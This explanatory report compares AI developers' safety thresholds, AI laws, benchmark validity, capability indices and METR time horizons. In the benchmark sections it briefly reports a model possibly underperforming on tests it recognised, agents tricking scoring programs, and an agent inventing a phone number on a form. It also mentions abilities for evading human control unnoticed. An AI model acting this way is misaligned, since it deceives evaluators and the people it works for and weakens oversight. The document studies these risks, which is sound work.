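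OpenAI uses automated benchmarks to help decide which tier a model is in. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a tier. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then looks at all the evidence and can ask for slower and more direct studies, such as laboratory trials. The group may clear a model if all its scores fall below the thresholds, but a high score alone isn't enough to place a model in a tier.

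The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It kept using the old ratings in the meantime and applied one in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

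### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, which was still the newest version in late September according to Rijo's (2026) *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The framework's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Google defines each as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody took precautions.

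One of these five levels covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. A third, exploratory level covers manipulation that systematically and substantially changes what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

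Version 3.1 adds an alert threshold slightly below each of these levels. A model that crosses it may reach the level itself in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. Google also added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One is a milder version of the weapons level, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to work around human control unnoticed. Karnofsky's original tripwires had no earlier warnings, so developers had to work out for themselves how far ahead to begin preparing.

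Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach the weapons, cyber or manipulation level, which should protect them from insiders and from thieves who don't work for a state. For the research levels, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to cover large-scale use inside the company, since a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before anyone outside has access.

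### The three policies side by side

| Threshold | Ability described | Must AI act without people? | Safeguard triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Helps people with basic training make and use a catastrophic weapon | No | Filters, access controls, protection against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces a rare specialist for a well-funded team | No | Similar protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
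| OpenAI, biology High | Helps novices create a known threat | No | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | Enables an expert to create a new threat, or produces one itself | Only if it produces the threat itself | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google, weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm | No | Security Level 2+ |
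| OpenAI, cyber High | Automates attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws | For much of the work | As for biology High, plus protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Breaks into many well-defended systems, or invents and executes new attacks | Yes | Halt, as above |
| Google, cyber | Helps attackers cause severe harm | No | Security Level 2+ |
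| Anthropic, automated research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles AI progress | Only for replacement | Security projects, full records of AI development, outside review |
| OpenAI, self-improvement High | Works like a good engineer assisting every researcher | No | Security controls |
| OpenAI, self-improvement Critical | Is a superhuman researcher, or speeds up progress fivefold | Yes | Halt, as above |
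| Google, acceleration | Has substantially sped up AI progress | No | Safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
| Google, automation | Does the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Yes | Safety review, as above |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects | To a moderate degree | Public account of abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
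| Google, manipulation | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | No | Security Level 2+ |

Most thresholds for misuse in these policies describe a model that helps a person, which fits the earlier conclusion that a person and a model can complete a dangerous chain together. Full autonomy appears mainly in the highest tiers and in research. Autonomous replication and adaptation, the milestone that Kinniment and colleagues proposed, has become less prominent. Anthropic used it as a threshold in 2023. A year later, the company decided that the ability did not justify stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered, and made it a checkpoint for further testing. OpenAI lists it among the subjects it is still researching.

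Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its recommendations on automated research cover any catastrophic misuse, but a model could become very good at hacking well before it could replace a research staff. This gap is surprising, since Anthropic restricts access to one of its products partly because of that product's hacking ability.

Each policy also measures a model's help against a different baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google a world without generative AI. All three sensibly avoid comparing each model with the one before it. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by a fifth, none would look alarming beside its predecessor, but together they would multiply the chance by about six.

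A fixed starting point doesn't show how much a new model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. OpenAI addresses this in a separate clause. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, remains more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. The clause is understandable, but it allows one careless developer to lower the standard for others.

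### Where the wording is weak

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is probably the most precise line in any of the three policies, and it comes late. The company would have to make a generational improvement, like the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. If "several" means six, then

6 months × 5 = 30 months, or 2.5 years of progress at the pace of 2024

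After six months at four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have gone through about six generations of models. With the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, the effective scaleup over those six months would be 9^2.5, or 243 times, compared with 3 times at normal speed and 9 times at double speed. A threshold meant to stop development before AI outruns human oversight might therefore not be formally crossed until most of the danger had arrived.

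OpenAI calls a sustained speed-up a lagging indicator and a superhuman research agent the leading indicator, and either is enough to meet the threshold. But the framework gives no test for when an agent is superhuman at research, so people could argue longest about the indicator that should come first. Waiting for a sustained speed-up makes some sense, since one lucky discovery might make a single month look extraordinary. But OpenAI could allow for that by taking precautions as soon as the speed-up appeared and lifting them if it faded.

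The consequence is also weaker than the word "halt" suggests. Development stops only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber tier and announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

Google's acceleration level has a similar timing problem, because it applies to a model whose use has already sped up AI progress. It also gives no figure for "substantially". The alert threshold should help with the timing, but it is hard to place a warning just below an undefined line. The automation level applies to a model that can do the work of "any team" of researchers, which could mean whichever team Google picks or at least one team. The first reading is stricter and more natural. The difference matters because a small team with routine work might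 be replaceable years before the most inventive one.

The policies also differ on cost. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on its researchers and AI could do all of their work for $4 billion. Anthropic would consider its threshold met, but under Google's wording the cost would be too high. Anthropic's choice seems better, since a company in a race might pay four times as much for researchers it can copy.

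Applying a threshold takes judgment even when there are numbers to go on. METR had access to extensive internal data when it examined Anthropic's case on automated research, but only partly agreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk from the company's July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If well-informed reviewers can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company will usually decide.

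### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act starts from computation. It presumes that a model over its line of 10^25 training operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for danger on a large scale. A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the size:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

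A developer whose model reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue against the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking account of its benchmark results, number of users and other evidence.

The Code of Practice adds capability thresholds. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached,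 which is close to a risk timeline stated in terms of capabilities.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets thresholds for computation, revenue and harm. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

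The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk and the safeguards that go with them, but it sets no capability threshold of its own. These developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow what they published. This gives a company's own tiers some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to write them loosely.

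California's threshold of fifty deaths is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths. Anthropic's threshold is higher still, as it reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms, such as threats to human existence or a breakdown of global systems. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe in California but fall outside both companies' main definitions. Both companies address the law in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to cover the Californian and European rules, says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

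New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than when it became law. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of a covered one. This was sensible because a small model can acquire dangerous abilities this way without much computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

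None of these laws is triggered by a model's dangerous capabilities, largely for practical reasons. A company needs to know before it trains a model whether the law will cover it, and the company can calculate the number of training operations in advance. That number is also hard to dispute. A regulator that had to prove a model could "meaningfully" help a novice might spend a year in court, by which time the model would be out of date.

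Computation has become a worse proxy since lawmakers adopted it, because an agent's success depends partly on how much computing power it uses while it works, and the thresholds count only training. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but it mainly requires developers to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 would have made them liable for failing to prevent catastrophic harm. A rough proxy does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. California's technology department must also recommend updates to the definitions every year.

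### The case for stating the risk itself

Laws that mention deaths and damage fall well short of a true risk threshold because they specify the severity of a harm but not its likelihood. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has the same gap. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that companies should specify likelihood too. A threshold that does so might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

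The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit the harm itself. This makes it possible to compare different dangers. A company that sets a risk threshold must also state how much harm it is prepared to accept, which it can avoid doing with a capability threshold.

Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice, for example, is set at a 10% chance of success for a novice. A model that gave a novice a 9% chance would not trigger it, yet if only one such person tried each year, there would be a catastrophic attack about every 11 years. Few people would accept that risk if it were stated openly. Karnofsky offered the 10% as an illustration, and he may have assumed that attempts would be much rarer, but readers can't tell that from the threshold.

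Working backward from an acceptable level of risk shows why risk thresholds are hard to use. Suppose that society would accept at most one additional attack in 10,000 years, and that 100 people a year would attempt one. The model could then raise each person's chance of success by no more than one in a million, an effect too small for any trial with novices to detect. If 1,000 people a year made an attempt, the permitted increase would fall to one in ten million. The limit therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows.

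Koessler and her colleagues accept this difficulty. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They also think that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their approach seems the best available compromise. Even a bad risk estimate would show what a company assumed about the number of attackers and their chances of success, and outsiders could then dispute those assumptions. The three company policies give outsiders very little of this information.

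### How outsiders have graded the policies

Independent graders have mostly given companies low marks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against criteria from established risk management, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have reached 52%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies' safety practices as a whole. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the three got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

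These grades predate the framework versions that Anthropic and Google published in 2026. They also depend on what the grader values. SaferAI rewards explicit risk limits like those in aviation, so a company that considers such figures meaningless for AI will score badly however careful it is. Google DeepMind said that the poor ratings of mid-2025 did not take all of its safety work into account. That may well be true, but it does not address criticism of what the framework leaves undefined.

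Reviews of the newer versions raise much the same concerns. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment. Mowshowitz wrote that the February version of Anthropic's policy relies mainly on trust, because the company can change it at any time and the wording is flexible throughout. He advised readers to treat it as a plan of action.

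Anthropic has given the fullest defence of flexible wording. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. It now also considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. The experience of saturated benchmarks supports keeping the tests flexible. The case for flexible thresholds is weaker, because a company can change how it measures an ability without changing which ability counts. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge whether the arguments are good enough.

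## What conventional benchmark scores can and cannot show

OpenAI and other developers use benchmark scores to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A conventional benchmark has fixed questions and automatic marking, so it is usually cheap to run and everyone can use the same one. But a score can be a poor guide to the harm a model could do, either overstating or understating it.

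### Saturation and leaked questions

When a test is saturated, meaning that leading models all score near the maximum, it can no longer reliably distinguish between them. The ARC-AGI series, a set of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, is an example. In the first version, from 2019, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores, lists ten releases between June and November 2026 that all scored exactly 98.5% on this version. Two of them, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are listed under the same day in September, and anyone who looked only at this test would have thought them equal. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 35%. Differences in test setup may account for part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

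A score will also be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data. Developers train models on text from the web, where test questions often end up. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a well-known case. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a likely sign that the original questions had leaked into the training data.

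Keeping questions secret prevents only the simplest kind of leak. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a puzzle from an earlier version of the test. The puzzle used numbers for colours, and the prompt neither named the test nor explained the numbers. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the test's colour code. The Foundation believes that leading models have practised, by accident or design, on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones are no longer really new to them. The model's use of the colour code is good evidence that it knew the format, but doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

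### Construct validity

A new test with secret questions can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues examined this in the largest part of the academic literature they could cover. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the earliest from 2018 and the latest from 2024. A keyword search and an AI filter reduced these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each one worked. They found that:

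- 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested;
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer has to be the same as the one in the key, and 41% used nothing else;
- 12% took all their questions from whatever material was readily available, and another 27% took some of them that way;
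- 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models;
- 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

These figures are fairly damning, but some depend on judgment, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also excludes tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include many that developers use to measure dangerous abilities.

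Building a test from available material can distort it in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Exact matching is popular because a computer can check a short answer almost instantly, while an expert might need hours to judge a plan. As a result, benchmarks contain many questions with one right answer and few of the open-ended problems that an attacker or a researcher has to solve. Automatic marking can also reward guessing. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions on a medical test with four options each. If it guesses the rest, its score rises to about 70%, but a doctor who relied on it would get a wrong answer 30% of the time. If it answered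 "I don't know" to those questions instead, it would score lower but be much safer to use.

Written biology tests don't measure hands-on skill. By September 2024, models could correct laboratory instructions on Lab-Bench almost as well as human experts. But a novice with correct instructions can still fail, perhaps by not recognising a contaminated culture or by handling the equipment clumsily. A written question cannot show whether the model's advice would help the novice overcome such problems. A high score suggests that lack of written knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle, but researchers need trials with real novices to find out whether lack of practical skill still is.

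### How the test setup changes the score

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the same model's score can change. The test consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered using it only if at least two completed every level without having seen the game before.

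The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (actions a typical person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

The test caps the credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight. A model that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person gets only 25%. When the test launched in March 2026, the highest score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That was a very poor result, but the formula also makes weak performances look weaker. In a game of five levels, a model that completed only the first, with five times as many actions as a person, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.3%.

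The Foundation studied 160 runs by two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%, and attributed their failures to reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. For example, the models noticed what single actions did without working out the rules, and they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout.

But part of the problem was the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an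 obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation is convincing. The model's reasoning errors were real, but it will make more of them if its earlier conclusions are repeatedly deleted.

The Foundation replied that a standard setup without special settings for each company allows fair comparisons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Foundation now reports results both with and without company-specific settings.

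| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The adapted run cost about $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the standard run. The choice of setup also affects how far apart models appear. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 15 points below Astra on the standard setup but less than two points below it on the adapted one.

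The adapted setup lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It is therefore a mistake to compare scores from the adapted setup with scores from the standard one. OpenAI's score on the standard setup rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. That is a huge improvement, but comparing 7.8% with the adapted setup's 99.9% would greatly overstate it.

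A setup can also make a model seem more capable than it is. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. In a more realistic case, supporting software built for this kind of game raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Help counts as good elicitation if it carries over to new tasks, as a working memory almost always does. Adding a strategy written for one type of puzzle is tuning to the test.

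Even a full score on a fair setup has a narrow meaning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The Foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim the model was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Why scores don't show how much better a model is

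If one model scores 40% on a hacking test and its successor scores 60%, the successor is probably better at hacking. But the scores do not show that it is 50% better, or that another 20 points would be an equal improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, a unit that represents the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale. People readily accept, likewise, that a student who gets six out of ten on a mathematics exam is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

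The size of a gain in score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. If half the questions depend on one skill, a model that learns it may gain 50 points, while a more important advance in another skill adds two. The practical value of a point also varies. An autopilot that makes the right decision 95% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in eliminating the last few errors. But a system that made a scientific breakthrough on 5% of its attempts could transform a field. Many kinds of hacking are closer to the second case, because an attacker can keep trying.

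A chart of scores cannot show that AI is halfway to a dangerous ability, or that progress toward it has doubled in speed. Rankings are more reliable, although two tests can rank the same models differently.

### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is an attempt to put many benchmarks on a common scale. Anthropic tracks the progress of its own models with a version called AECI. Lewis gives the equation behind ECI:

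score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its steepness, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%:

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the model scoring 88% is three units ahead of the one scoring 27%.

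Epoch knows only the scores, so it searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them across about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. This lets Epoch compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models' results connect the tests. It also reduces the problem of saturation, because harder benchmarks can extend the scale after older ones stop distinguishing between models.

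The numbers are arbitrary. GPT-5's value went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale. This matters because the units, unlike degrees of temperature, may not represent equal gains in capability. Their size depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis points out that real benchmarks follow this curve only approximately, and that other curves could fit the scores just as well while spacing the models differently.

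The choice of component tests probably matters more. If Epoch added several hard coding benchmarks, a model unusually good at coding would rise on the index, even though its abilities had not changed. ECI began to climb faster in 2024, around when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. But researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. According to Lewis, benchmarks released since then are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and this could explain the apparent acceleration.

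Epoch checked its result against three other measures and found the same acceleration in two of them. Lewis suspects a similar distortion in those two measures but accepts that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. The acceleration may well have been real, but ECI alone cannot show whether it was.

An index also combines abilities that people have to assess separately when making safety decisions. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have matching ECI scores, but this doesn't mean they are equally dangerous in any particular field. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he quotes OpenAI's judgment that Astra had reached the Critical tier in cybersecurity but only the High tier in biology, a difference that a single number can't show.

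### Using benchmarks to rule dangers out

Benchmarks are still very useful. Running GPT-6.2 Sol on ARC-AGI-1 costs about six cents per puzzle, and anyone with access can repeat the test. This makes it practical to test every new version of a model during development. A good benchmark can also reveal a new kind of ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years while language models grew enormously, then rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models. The Foundation says that no other benchmark of the time identified the change so precisely. The Foundation is not a neutral judge, but the jump in scores did come before many of AI agents' practical successes.

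In safety work, benchmarks are better at ruling dangers out than at confirming them, because a dangerous task requires much more than knowledge. An example with invented numbers shows how unequal the two kinds of result are. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide a novice successfully. Of the models that could, 95% would pass a certain knowledge test, and so would half of the models that couldn't. Then

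chance of danger after a fail = (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 2.4%

chance of danger after a pass = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 32%

Failing the test makes the danger about eight times less likely, but passing raises the estimate only from 20% to 32%. It therefore makes sense to treat a high score as an early trigger for closer study, as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds, rather than as proof that a model is dangerous.

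This kind of screening stops working once scores are high. If nearly all models pass, including the harmless ones, a pass leaves the developer's estimate close to 20%, and the developer rarely gets the reassurance of a fail. The developer could write harder tests, but each will be useful only until models can pass it too.

Low scores are reassuring only if they reflect the model's full ability. If poor elicitation caused 30% of the dangerous models in the example to fail, the chance that a model that failed is dangerous would be 13% instead of 2.4%. A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and its results on some biology tests were slightly worse. Mowshowitz worried that the model might be holding back. A small drop could easily have an innocent explanation, but a developer that wants to rely on low scores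 has to rule out deliberate failure.

### Open-world evaluations

Another approach is to give an agent a real job and study in detail what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation. It usually involves one or a few long tasks, often with real users or services. Evaluators may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Experts then read the records of the agent's work instead of relying on a single score.

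Kapoor and colleagues want such evaluations to complement benchmarks, mainly because they can reveal what an agent can do under favourable conditions. When a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, evaluators can't spend much on each one, so they may miss abilities that require a large budget. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel. In another experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers, stock and money.

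For their first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in whether the agent could deal with certificates, forms and a review process it did not control. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online and submitted everything to Apple, which approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a failing by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

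The records contained details that a pass mark would have left out. When a form asked for a telephone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. It also found a way, unprompted, to cut the cost of its checks from $35 to $3 an hour. The app had defects, including a sound switch that did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because people might soon use agents to flood the store with apps.

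The weakness of this approach is its tiny samples. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such results cannot reliably rank models, and that human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved alone. These problems are serious for a business that needs an agent to work every day, but they matter less for an early warning about misuse, since an attacker may need only one success.

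Open-world evaluation is also least practical for the worst dangers. Testers can let an agent publish a harmless app, but they cannot let it attack a real power grid or make a real pathogen.

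## Tests of agents on long tasks

An open-world evaluation can show a lot about how an agent handles one job, but is a poor way to track progress from model to model. METR, the non-profit that tested early agents for autonomous replication, tracks progress with a large set of tasks of very different lengths and reports each agent's result as a time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

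According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. People often mistake the figure for how long an agent can work alone.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest 66 take one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the one file in a list that contains a program. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, and the last seven are research problems that should take an expert eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour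 task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours instead of two and a half.

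People also failed about half the time on the two sets of longer tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 timed attempts (51%). Some may have given up or run out of time, but a 50% success rate for an agent is still better than it sounds.

METR then gives the model suitable tools, adjusts the setup on separate practice tasks, and runs the resulting agent six times on each real task. A program scores most of the results. Staff review any run in which the agent seems to have tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Tasks that belong to a group of similar tasks each count for less, so an agent can't get a high score just by being good at one kind of task.

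Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for its capability index. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task changes the bracket by the same amount as going from ten hours to 20. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results, and can then calculate the task length for any success rate.

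### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to recover the slope. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. So

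doublings of task length between the two points = log₂(289 ÷ 27) = 3.42

β = 1.39 ÷ 3.42 = 0.41 per doubling

At 99%, the odds are 99 to one, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.60. The curve therefore reaches 99% at a task length 4.60 ÷ 0.41, or about 11.3, doublings below 289 minutes (using the unrounded slope):

99% time horizon = 289 minutes ÷ 2^11.3 ≈ 7 seconds

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
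|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

METR measured only the first two rows, and the last row should not be taken literally. The task set includes some tasks that take a few seconds, but far too few to distinguish a 99% success rate from 97%. The result would also be very sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. If the answer key were wrong for two short tasks in 100, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% time horizon. For much the same reasons, METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons.

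The seven-second figure also depends on the shape of the curve. The curve would be different if an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as in the earlier formula for jobs made of equally reliable steps. An agent like that which finished half of its 289-minute tasks would finish 80% of its 93-minute tasks and 99% of its four-minute tasks. The measured 80% figure for Opus 4.5 is 27 minutes, so that model fits it badly.

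A likely reason is that failures cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who could retry freely might therefore eventually complete about two-thirds of such tasks, while someone who needed the agent to succeed the first time could rely on it for only about a third.

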